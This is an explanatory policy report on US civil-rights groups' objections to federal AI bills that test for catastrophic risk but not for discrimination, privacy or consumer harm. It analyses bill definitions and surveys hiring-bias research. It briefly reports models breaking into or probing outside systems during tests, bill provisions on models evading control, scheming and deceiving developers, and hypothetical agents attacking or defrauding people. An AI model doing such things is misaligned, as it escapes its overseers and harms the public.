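# Civil-Rights and Accountability Groups' Critique of Federal AI Testing Focused on Catastrophic Risk

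## The groups, the bills and the two kinds of testing in dispute

Since 2025, members of the US Congress have proposed a series of bills that would subject developers of the most powerful AI models to outside assessment for catastrophic risks: help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. Civil-rights organisations object that these bills leave out testing for discrimination, privacy violations and consumer harm. Accountability groups, which are research and advocacy bodies that seek to hold technology companies legally responsible for harm, raise overlapping objections, and some add that talk of human extinction serves the industry's interests.

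Much of the disagreement concerns two tests. One checks whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, and the other whether a hiring system rejects qualified Black applicants more often than qualified white ones.

### What each test measures

The weapons test is a capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do something dangerous. Testers give the model tasks, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure for a virus or breaking into a practice network, and score how far it gets. They test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which the bills define mainly by the computing power used to train them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test a model before its developer may release it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill,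 would instead require the largest developers to hire a licensed private assessor for continuing review. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan gives the act's threshold for harm as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

A bias audit measures whether a system's outcomes differ between protected groups, such as racial groups or men and women. Suppose a screening tool sends 50 of 100 white applicants to interview, and 30 of 100 Black applicants with similar qualifications. Dividing the lower selection rate (30%) by the higher (50%) gives an impact ratio of 0.6, where 1 would mean equal selection rates. An auditor can run this test on old or invented applications before launch, but the most informative data come from the tool's decisions about real people, and the deployer (the employer, landlord or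 bank using it) usually holds those data. In the *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights calls for independent audits in housing, employment, credit, education, insurance, health care and public benefits.

Neither test can replace the other. A model that can't complete any weapons task may still rank job applicants unfairly, and a hiring tool can be a program too small to reach any computing-power threshold.

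The law determines whether a disparity measured by an audit is unlawful. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a rule or system is unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent. The US Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which concerned a company that required high-school diplomas and aptitude-test scores for jobs that did not need them. The doctrine matters more with software because a system can discriminate without anyone intending it to. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights gives the example of a screening system that labels applicants "qualified" only when they resemble past hires, at a firm whose past hires were mostly white. A rejected applicant would have almost no evidence of intent. The coalition warns that the current administration is trying to eliminate disparate-impact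 liability, which would leave victims having to prove intent.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has caused more of the public dispute than the tests have, though it is unrelated to how either test works. Congress can write a federal rule as a floor, which lets states add stricter requirements, or as a ceiling, which does not. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would set a ceiling, but only for state laws on how companies develop models.

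### The groups

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, founded in 1950, is a coalition of more than 240 national organisations, including the National Urban League and UnidosUS. Its Center for Civil Rights and Technology handles its work on AI. Grants and donations provide most of its funding.

The AI Now Institute, which began at New York University in 2017, is a small research institute that mainly studies the power of large technology companies. Most of its funding comes from foundations. Data & Society, also in New York, employs social scientists to study how automation affects people's lives. The researcher danah boyd founded it with early support from Microsoft, and foundations now provide most of its funding. Neither group has a mass membership, and both speak as experts.

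Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971, lobbies and litigates for consumers and refuses corporate and government money. The Consumer Federation of America is an association of nonprofit consumer groups, and its funding comes from their dues and grants. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), in Washington, works on privacy through research, lobbying and lawsuits. Its funding comes from grants, donations and some money that courts award it from class-action settlements.

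The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) defends civil liberties online and, unlike the other groups, has technology companies among its donors. It also differs from them on testing. In September 2026, CDT and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, led a letter asking the White House to publish how it reviews frontier models before release (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The request suggests that CDT does not consider such testing a distraction.

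### The federal proposals in order

- September 2025: Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938).
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft for comment, as the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).
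- 21 July 2026: Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925.
- 10 September 2026: Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, revealed that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting a bill.
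- 29 September 2026: those talks had reached a standstill, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.
- 19 November 2026: Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, described in a release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

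Events outside Congress explain the crowding in September. An Anthropic researcher resigned, publicly warning about self-improving AI, and several companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems during tests. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal used those incidents to press for a vote on their year-old bill. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and on 29 September the White House and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord instead, as *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

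That leaves three introduced bills on frontier testing pending in December 2026 (Hawley and Blumenthal's, Warner's and the FRONTIER Act), plus the SAFE AI outline, whose sponsors have yet to release bill text, and whatever the Senate negotiators can revive. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Separately, Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Edward Markey's Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356 and S. 3308) targets bias and discrimination by algorithms. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed that it had not advanced beyond introduction as of August.

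### What the groups have put on record

In a letter dated 16 July 2026, the Leadership Conference and 29 other organisations asked the co-chairs of a commission on AI set up by House Democrats for mandatory bias testing, privacy rules, strong enforcement, disparate-impact liability in statute, help for displaced workers and no preemption. The letter does not mention capability evaluation, biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so reading it as hostile to capability evaluation would go beyond its text. It predates the FRONTIER Act by a week, so it cannot be a response to that bill, and it does not name the June draft either.

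The sharper statement came on 5 August, when the coalition's technology centre and seven co-signers responded to a Senate Commerce Committee session. "Guardrails absent civil rights protections are not meaningful guardrails," they wrote in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup*. The committee was working on several technology bills that day, and the signers credited it with privacy protections for users under 18 but complained about what was missing for everyone else. They were not dismissing catastrophic-risk testing, though the quotation can sound that way out of context. They also called for "a national standard", which is consistent with July's refusal of preemption only if states can exceed that standard.

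Both documents rely on a poll by the coalition's own technology centre, in which 75% of respondents wanted companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that their systems do not discriminate. The poll is decent evidence of demand for bias audits, though the coalition has an interest in the result. It is not evidence that the public would put bias audits ahead of weapons tests, because the question as reported did not offer that choice.

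Signatures also need careful interpretation. CDT, Data & Society and Public Citizen signed the July letter, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, which spends much of its effort on frontier safety. AI Now, EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America did not. AI Now did sign an 18 June letter against the Great American AI Act. In that letter, which Check My Ads posted, the signers wrote that they are "not against a national approach to AI". More than 130 groups joined it, according to *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), a release from the convener, Demand Progress. Signing such a broad letter shows that a group opposes the bill, but reveals very little about its view of capability evaluation.

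### Four separate claims

The critique contains at least four claims, though people often treat it as a single complaint that Congress is worrying about the wrong thing. A person can accept any one claim and reject the rest, and each needs its own evidence.

The Leadership Conference argues that federal AI law should cover discrimination, privacy and access to redress, and that a law without them fails the people AI already affects. This objection is compatible with capability evaluation being useful, and Congress could meet it by adding a civil-rights title to a frontier bill or by passing a second bill. The reason to insist on including these protections in the first bill is practical. Gold's sources thought the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune draft was the only one with a chance before 2027, and if Congress passes only one major AI law in several years, whatever it leaves out may stay out for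 a long time. Supporters of a narrow bill answer that it is better than no bill. Representative Scott Peters, who backed the June draft, conceded that it would not address every issue and called it "an encouraging first step". Hawley and Blumenthal's bill omits less, since it counts serious erosion of civil liberties among the harms to test for.

The widest coalition objects that Congress would trade away protections that states have already passed, or soon might, in return for federal testing. Public Citizen condemned the June draft on this ground the day it appeared, in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), and the AI Now Institute urges legislators to keep speaking out against federal attempts to block state laws. The strength of the objection depends almost entirely on how each bill is drafted. The FRONTIER Act would bar new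 state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting but leave generally applicable laws in place. The September Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Jacobs, by contrast, describes the SAFE AI proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling". If the eventual text matches her description, this objection would lose most of its force against that bill, but the omission claim would be unaffected.

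Another criticism is that capability evaluations are weaker evidence of real danger than their sponsors suppose, either because laboratory exercises differ from real conditions or because the evaluators depend on the company they are testing. This criticism could apply even to a law that covered every harm and overrode no state law, and someone very worried about catastrophe could share it. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who speaks for none of these groups, gave lawmakers a mild version when he said that testing before release matters but is not enough. Biometric Update reports that he also asked for reports of harm after release. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act seem to recognize part of the problem, since their bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the licensed assessors are independent of the AI industry.

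The remaining claim, in its strong form, is that existential-risk framing serves the AI companies. This framing presents AI policy chiefly as a matter of preventing human extinction or permanent loss of control. According to the claim, it makes the companies' products sound immensely powerful, draws attention away from the harm those products do now, and suits firms rich enough to pay for compliance. Weaker statements are often mistaken for this claim. Sarah Myers West of AI Now has warned that the largest companies' agendas may shape federal policy, which could be true whatever anyone believes about extinction. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen was attacking preemption when he called the June draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating".

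The strong form is the hardest of the four to test because the same conduct supports opposite readings. OpenAI is lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and cites its own models as the reason. A company might do that because it wants rules it finds acceptable or because it is afraid of its own models.

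## What the bills test and what their definitions leave out

Whether the bills omit discrimination, privacy and consumer harm is easier to settle than the companies' motives, because the bills define what they cover. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is 74 pages long, and the first nine mostly determine what the rest applies to. Nearly all of its testing duties concern "catastrophic risk", so the bill generally does not require testing for harms outside that definition.

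### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. The Biden administration first used this threshold in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that Grok 3 passed it in February 2025 and that the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The think tank sees little technical basis for the threshold. Developers can also stay under it by distilling a large model, or training a small one to imitate it. The July bill would let regulators raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could exempt harmless models but not extend the rules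 to a small, dangerous one.

Duties increase with a company's size, measured over the previous 36 months:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, stating its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment. It must also report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also register, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
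- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor that the government licenses.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies would be in the top tier. A company must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a lab that had spent $20 billion but sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier, however capable its model.

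The published framework describes how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release or use internally. The company chooses its own risk thresholds, within minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would write. The annual auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. At least every six months, the IVO must report to the company and, at the same time, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The company then has 14 days to describe its corrective measures, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether they are adequate.

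The bill doesn't require approval before release, so a developer can launch a model between two reports without asking anyone. But the Commerce Secretary can issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days, during which the company can demand a hearing. The Secretary can follow it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that order for as long as the danger persists. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones can bring ten years in prison. These orders can apply to frontier developers of any size, including the lab with no revenue.

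### What counts as a catastrophe, and how much risk is acceptable

A catastrophic risk, in the July text, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- It gives help that is not publicly available towards a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
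- It acts without meaningful human oversight, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from a combination of programs if the model contributed little to the harm.

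The bill requires developers to reduce catastrophic risk until the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, taking account of the probability and magnitude of both. The natural way to compare them is to multiply each benefit and each catastrophe by its probability, then compare the total for benefits with the total for catastrophes. A model with a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $10 billion a year. It would pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion a year, but if they were $8 billion, the developer would have to bring the chance of disaster below 0.8%. The bill sets no fixed ceiling on risk, so a more useful model may carry more of it. It also sets no dollar value on a life, so the assessor would have to choose one or find some other way to weigh 200 possible deaths against the benefits of a cheaper office assistant.

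The comparison can also leave out harms that matter to the civil-rights groups. An assessor could count faster hiring among a model's benefits, but would have to weigh those benefits only against catastrophic risk, not against the harm to qualified people whom the model wrongly rejected. The assessor could subtract that harm from the benefits, but the bill doesn't require it.

### A résumé screener that rejects 100,000 people

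Suppose a software company builds a résumé screener on a frontier model from one of the largest developers. Employers across the country adopt it, and over a year it wrongly rejects 100,000 qualified applicants, a disproportionate share of them Black. The model exceeds the computing threshold, so its developer has duties under the FRONTIER Act. The harm was foreseeable, and the model materially contributed to it by ranking the applicants. So far, the case fits the definition of catastrophic risk.

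It fails on the kind of harm. Far more than 50 people are victims, but none has died, and losing a job opportunity is not a serious injury in the ordinary sense. The bill leaves "serious injury" undefined and elsewhere uses the narrower phrase "serious physical injury", so a lawyer might argue that the broader wording covers psychological or economic injury, though a court would probably be hard to persuade.

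The applicants' lost wages probably wouldn't qualify either, even if each applicant lost $20,000 and the total reached $2 billion, twice the threshold. The bill counts only damage to property or loss of it. Its definition includes intangible property, but a job that somebody hoped to get is not obviously property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a case about the constitutional right to due process, the Supreme Court held that a person has a property interest in a job only with a legitimate claim of entitlement to it, and the applicants would have only a hope of being hired.

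There is also no single incident, because thousands of employers made these decisions on different days. The developer's critics could argue that one faulty update was the incident, and that argument would be stronger if the update had caused every rejection in one night.

Even if Congress counted lost wages as property and a year of rejections as one incident, the screener would still fall outside the definition, because it did nothing on the list. It did not help with a weapon, and rejecting an applicant is not a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. It also did not evade anyone's control, because it sorted applicants as employers intended.

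The developer would therefore have no duty to assess this risk, and the IVO would have no reason to look for it. Nobody would have to report the rejections as a critical safety incident, a term that covers stolen model weights, loss of control, certain cases of a model deceiving its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The developer could list hiring as an intended use in its release report without giving any figures on bias.

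By contrast, suppose an unsupervised AI agent running on the same model breaks into a payment company and destroys records and software worth $1.2 billion. This case qualifies because the agent carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and caused more than $1 billion in property losses in one incident. Intangible property counts toward that total, but a fall in the company's share price would not. Because the definition concerns risk, the developer's duties would begin before any break-in, as soon as such an attack was foreseeable and material.

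The two cases differ in more than severity. If a hospital's triage program wrongly sent patients home and 60 of them died, the harm would meet the casualty threshold but probably not the requirements for a single incident and listed conduct. Consumer fraud comes closer to qualifying than discrimination does. An unsupervised agent that tricked people out of their savings would be committing theft by false pretense, which is listed conduct, and savings are property. But the agent would have to take more than $1 billion in a single incident.

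### How the other federal bills compare

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has the broadest stated concerns. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) opens by listing civil liberties and healthy labor markets among the things that advanced AI puts at risk. The detailed instructions in the U.S. Senate text are narrower. They require the oversight plan for Congress to analyze test results on behavior such as weaponization potential, self-replication, scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims), autonomous decision-making and automated AI development. According to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, officials would have 360 days to produce the plan and could recommend nationalization as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

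Accounts differ on what the bill would require before an AI system could be released. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban on release until a system meets the bill's safety criteria. ObjectSecurity, a security company, describes a ban on release unless the developer complies with the testing program, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Under ObjectSecurity's reading, a developer that cooperated fully and got alarming results might still be free to release its model.

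The Great American AI Act, the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, devoted only one of its four main titles to frontier governance. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have required IVO audits twice a year under the Director of CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, and its audit and disclosure duties would have expired after three years. The revenue threshold for large developers was $500 million in the previous calendar year, Roll Call reported. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the draft, explains that an attorney general could have asked a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous.

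The newest proposals are stronger. In early December, the SAFE AI sponsors followed their outline with a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, though Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would set up evaluations and could block dangerous models. None would displace stronger state laws.

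| Proposal | Developers covered | Harms it addresses | Who assesses | Power to block release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | Those above a computing-power threshold | Weapons, loss of control, self-replication, scheming; also names civil liberties and labor markets | Energy Department | Yes, if the developer does not comply |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Frontier developers, with audits for those above $500 million in yearly revenue | Catastrophic risk; separate provisions on fraud and layoffs | IVOs licensed by CAISI | Through a court, at an attorney general's request |
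| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Frontier developers | Catastrophic risk | IVOs, without binding federal safety standards | Yes, by the government |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff, December 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models | Dangers from frontier development | IVOs, under a licensing regulator | Yes, since release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December 2026) | Frontier developers | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security; runaway AI research | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary |

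The SAFE AI draft goes furthest on frontier risk. Government evaluators would test models against government standards before a company used them internally or released them. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

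The December proposals appear to change little on discrimination and privacy. Hashim and colleagues describe no provision on either in their comparison of the three. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, presenting the SAFE AI outline in a release from her office, listed threats to public safety, critical infrastructure, national security and "the systems we all depend on". Schiff's office described the MONITOR Act as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development, in a release that Targeted News Service carried on 3 December.

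The SAFE AI draft's liability rule might cover some consumer harm, because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Someone whose account an AI agent emptied by mistake would have a plausible claim. A job applicant rejected by a biased model is also a third party, and the developer presumably did not intend the bias. But the employer wanted the model to reject people, so whether a biased rejection is an "unintended action" would depend on the final wording.

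Other proposals have a similar focus. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). In the stalled Senate talks, aides described a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats, Stan reported. Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Lawmakers and at least one leading company have converged on a definition of catastrophic risk but disagree about how much power to attach to it.

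### The executive branch's own review

The government already reviews frontier models before release, independently of these bills. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration's attitude changed markedly in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. Officials had dismissed national-security worries about AI for months before that. An executive order on voluntary federal review followed, days before the draft Great American AI Act came out, according to Roll Call.

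The review has since become less voluntary in practice. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. So the largest developers may have outside auditors before Congress passes legislation.

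It is hard to tell which harms the review covers, because the Center for Democracy & Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation were still asking the White House in September to publish how it reviews models. Until it does, civil-rights groups can't check whether reviewers look at discrimination, and developers can't be sure what would make a model fail. The July FRONTIER Act would have replaced part of this arrangement. Federal officials, including the President, could have restricted a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency order, and developers could have sued over any other attempt. Officials would have had to give written reasons, but only about catastrophic risk.

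### The omission complaint and the case for a narrow bill

The Consumer Federation of America stated the complaint most directly, the day after the June draft appeared. In its *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026), Ben Winters, its director of AI and data privacy, said that Americans want legislation that "protects their data, pocketbooks, livelihood, and communities" and that the draft "fails to do any of this". He urged Congress to pass other bills rather than amend the draft. Those bills cover privacy, AI-generated scams, dangerous chatbots, data centers and surveillance pricing (using personal data to set a customer's price).

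In its June release, Public Citizen tied the omission to the states' loss of power, arguing that Congress would decline to protect consumers, workers and children while stopping states from protecting them.

Winters overstated his case against the June draft. It incorporated the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, as DLA Piper notes, and fraud is a threat to pocketbooks. It would also have required companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That provision bears on livelihoods, though only by producing information. His complaint became more accurate in July with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan developed from the draft's framework. The act contains neither the fraud provisions nor the layoff disclosures. The word "discrimination" does not appear in its text, and "civil rights" appears only once, in a clause that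 leaves states free to regulate the organizations that use AI.

Public Citizen also backs catastrophic-risk tests. In September, it signed a letter to Senate leaders with Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asking for binding safety standards and independent evaluations of advanced models. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), cites "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". It presents its demands as a minimum and lists whistleblowers and child safety as further matters for Congress, but it does not include a request for bias testing. Public Citizen's signature suggests that the group will support a request about frontier risk that leaves discrimination to be addressed later.

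Supporters of narrow bills reply the scope is deliberate. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is a good reason for sparing small companies, but not for having an assessor already working at the five largest examine weapons risk and ignore discrimination.

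The Center for Data Innovation offers a better explanation. It argues that frontier laws concern how companies build a few very capable models, while discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data depend on how people use a system and belong in separate rules. The résumé screener supports this argument, because two employers could use the same model and get different results if they gave it different instructions or attracted different applicants. A test of the model alone would miss much of that difference.

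But the argument works only if the separate rules exist. The center's examples are all state measures: a Colorado statute, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act and California regulations. Elsewhere, a rejected applicant must rely mainly on general civil-rights law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on job discrimination, applies when an employer uses software to choose among applicants, so the FRONTIER Act would not make a biased screener legal by omitting it. But Title VII does not require anyone to test the screener before using it, and an applicant who receives a form rejection may not know that software was involved. Existing federal law will protect applicants even less if the administration succeeds in ending disparate-impact liability.

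Capacity is the most practical argument for a narrow bill. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, says a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. That is manageable for roughly five labs, but it would not be if the bill also covered every employer, landlord and bank that uses AI.

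This is a strong objection to having CAISI do the bias audits, but a much weaker one to requiring audits at all. Congress could assign them to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which already enforces Title VII, or make deployers pay private auditors, much as the FRONTIER Act makes developers pay IVOs. It could also add a requirement to the FRONTIER Act that the report accompanying each new model include bias results for the intended uses it lists. That would add little to CAISI's work, but it would also reveal little about the screener, because the developer would be testing the model without the employer's instructions or the records of which applicants the employer rejected.

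## Evidence of the harms that capability tests do not measure

The complaint that federal testing omits other harms matters only if AI systems are already harming people in ways that a weapons test would miss. The evidence for this is uneven. Researchers have found biased software in use in American hospitals, but recent tests of language models often find little racial bias, or bias in favor of Black people and women. Companies openly reuse what people tell chatbots, but many of the most serious accounts of chatbots harming children come from lawsuits that no court has decided.

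### How software discriminates without anyone intending it

The best-documented case comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a 2019 paper by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. Hospitals and insurers were using a commercial program to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program scored Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients who qualified for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

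A test of how well the program predicted costs would not have revealed the problem. Its designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict, which is a form of biased labeling. In its July letter, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights lists other ways that discrimination can arise:

- **Unrepresentative data:** a facial-recognition system learns mostly from white faces.
- **Biased records:** a home-valuation system learns from prices that redlining (the refusal to lend in Black neighborhoods) had pushed down, and reproduces them.
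- **Badly weighted features:** a screening tool rejects a strong applicant for lacking a quality that the employer considered merely nice to have.
- **Feedback loops:** a policing system sends officers to an area, treats the extra police activity as extra crime, and sends more officers.
- **Use outside the intended setting:** a utility applies a program built on urban energy data to rural communities.

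The letter offers these as examples and doesn't estimate how common any of them is. An evaluator could check the training data for missing faces before launch, but the policing feedback loop begins only when officers act on the predictions.

### Language models that screen résumés

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models as recruiters. It used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and four invented pairs of applicants for each, making 24,024 pairs. The résumés in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models gave a yes-or-no answer on whether to offer each applicant a phone interview.

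GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose only the white-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. That is larger than the 1.6-point gap economists found when they sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other six showed no significant difference after correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favored men by 1.92 points, while most later models favored women, in one case by 5.8 points.

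This is good evidence that today's language models don't simply copy the prejudices of human recruiters. That doesn't make the models fair, because Title VII protects white and male applicants too. If an employer used a model with a 3-point gap to screen 500,000 white applicants, about 15,000 of them would miss an interview they would have got with a different name.

The wording of a job advertisement can also bias how a model scores candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the advertisements they gave to six models that anyone can download. Assertive, "agentic" language lowered the scores of female candidates, with an effect of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Language that hinted at excluding people lowered the scores of non-white candidates much more, with effects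 of 0.65 to 0.76. But most of the bias depended on the researchers stating the candidate's race or sex outright, which few résumés do.

The format of the question can also affect a bias audit's results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was statistically significant after correction. Asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as the names did, so a vendor could pass an audit in one format and sell a product that uses the other.

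### Where *Mobley v. Workday* stands

The leading American lawsuit over hiring software has not yet established whether the software discriminated. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its tools and that every one rejected him, sometimes within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026). The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff. Workday disputes this. Its spokesperson told ITPro that the software "looks only at job qualifications" (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

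In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact case proceed. In March 2026 she kept the age claims and dismissed the California and disability claims, as MLex reported in *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026). The California claims were back by June, when she refused to dismiss them, and in July she denied Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's case page. These rulings decide which claims the plaintiffs may try to prove, and none is a finding of discrimination.

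The current dispute is over who can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and in September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's filings. The company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people, that employers switch on and configure the features themselves, and that applicants described the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that had not.

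That last argument is weak. By the plaintiffs' figures, Workday customers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, so rejection was the usual result with or without AI. Workday has a better point about the data, since the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the records they obtained contain no ages. Nearly four years into the case, the parties still disagree about whom the software scored, information that a routine audit at each employer could have recorded.

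### Racial steering in housing advice

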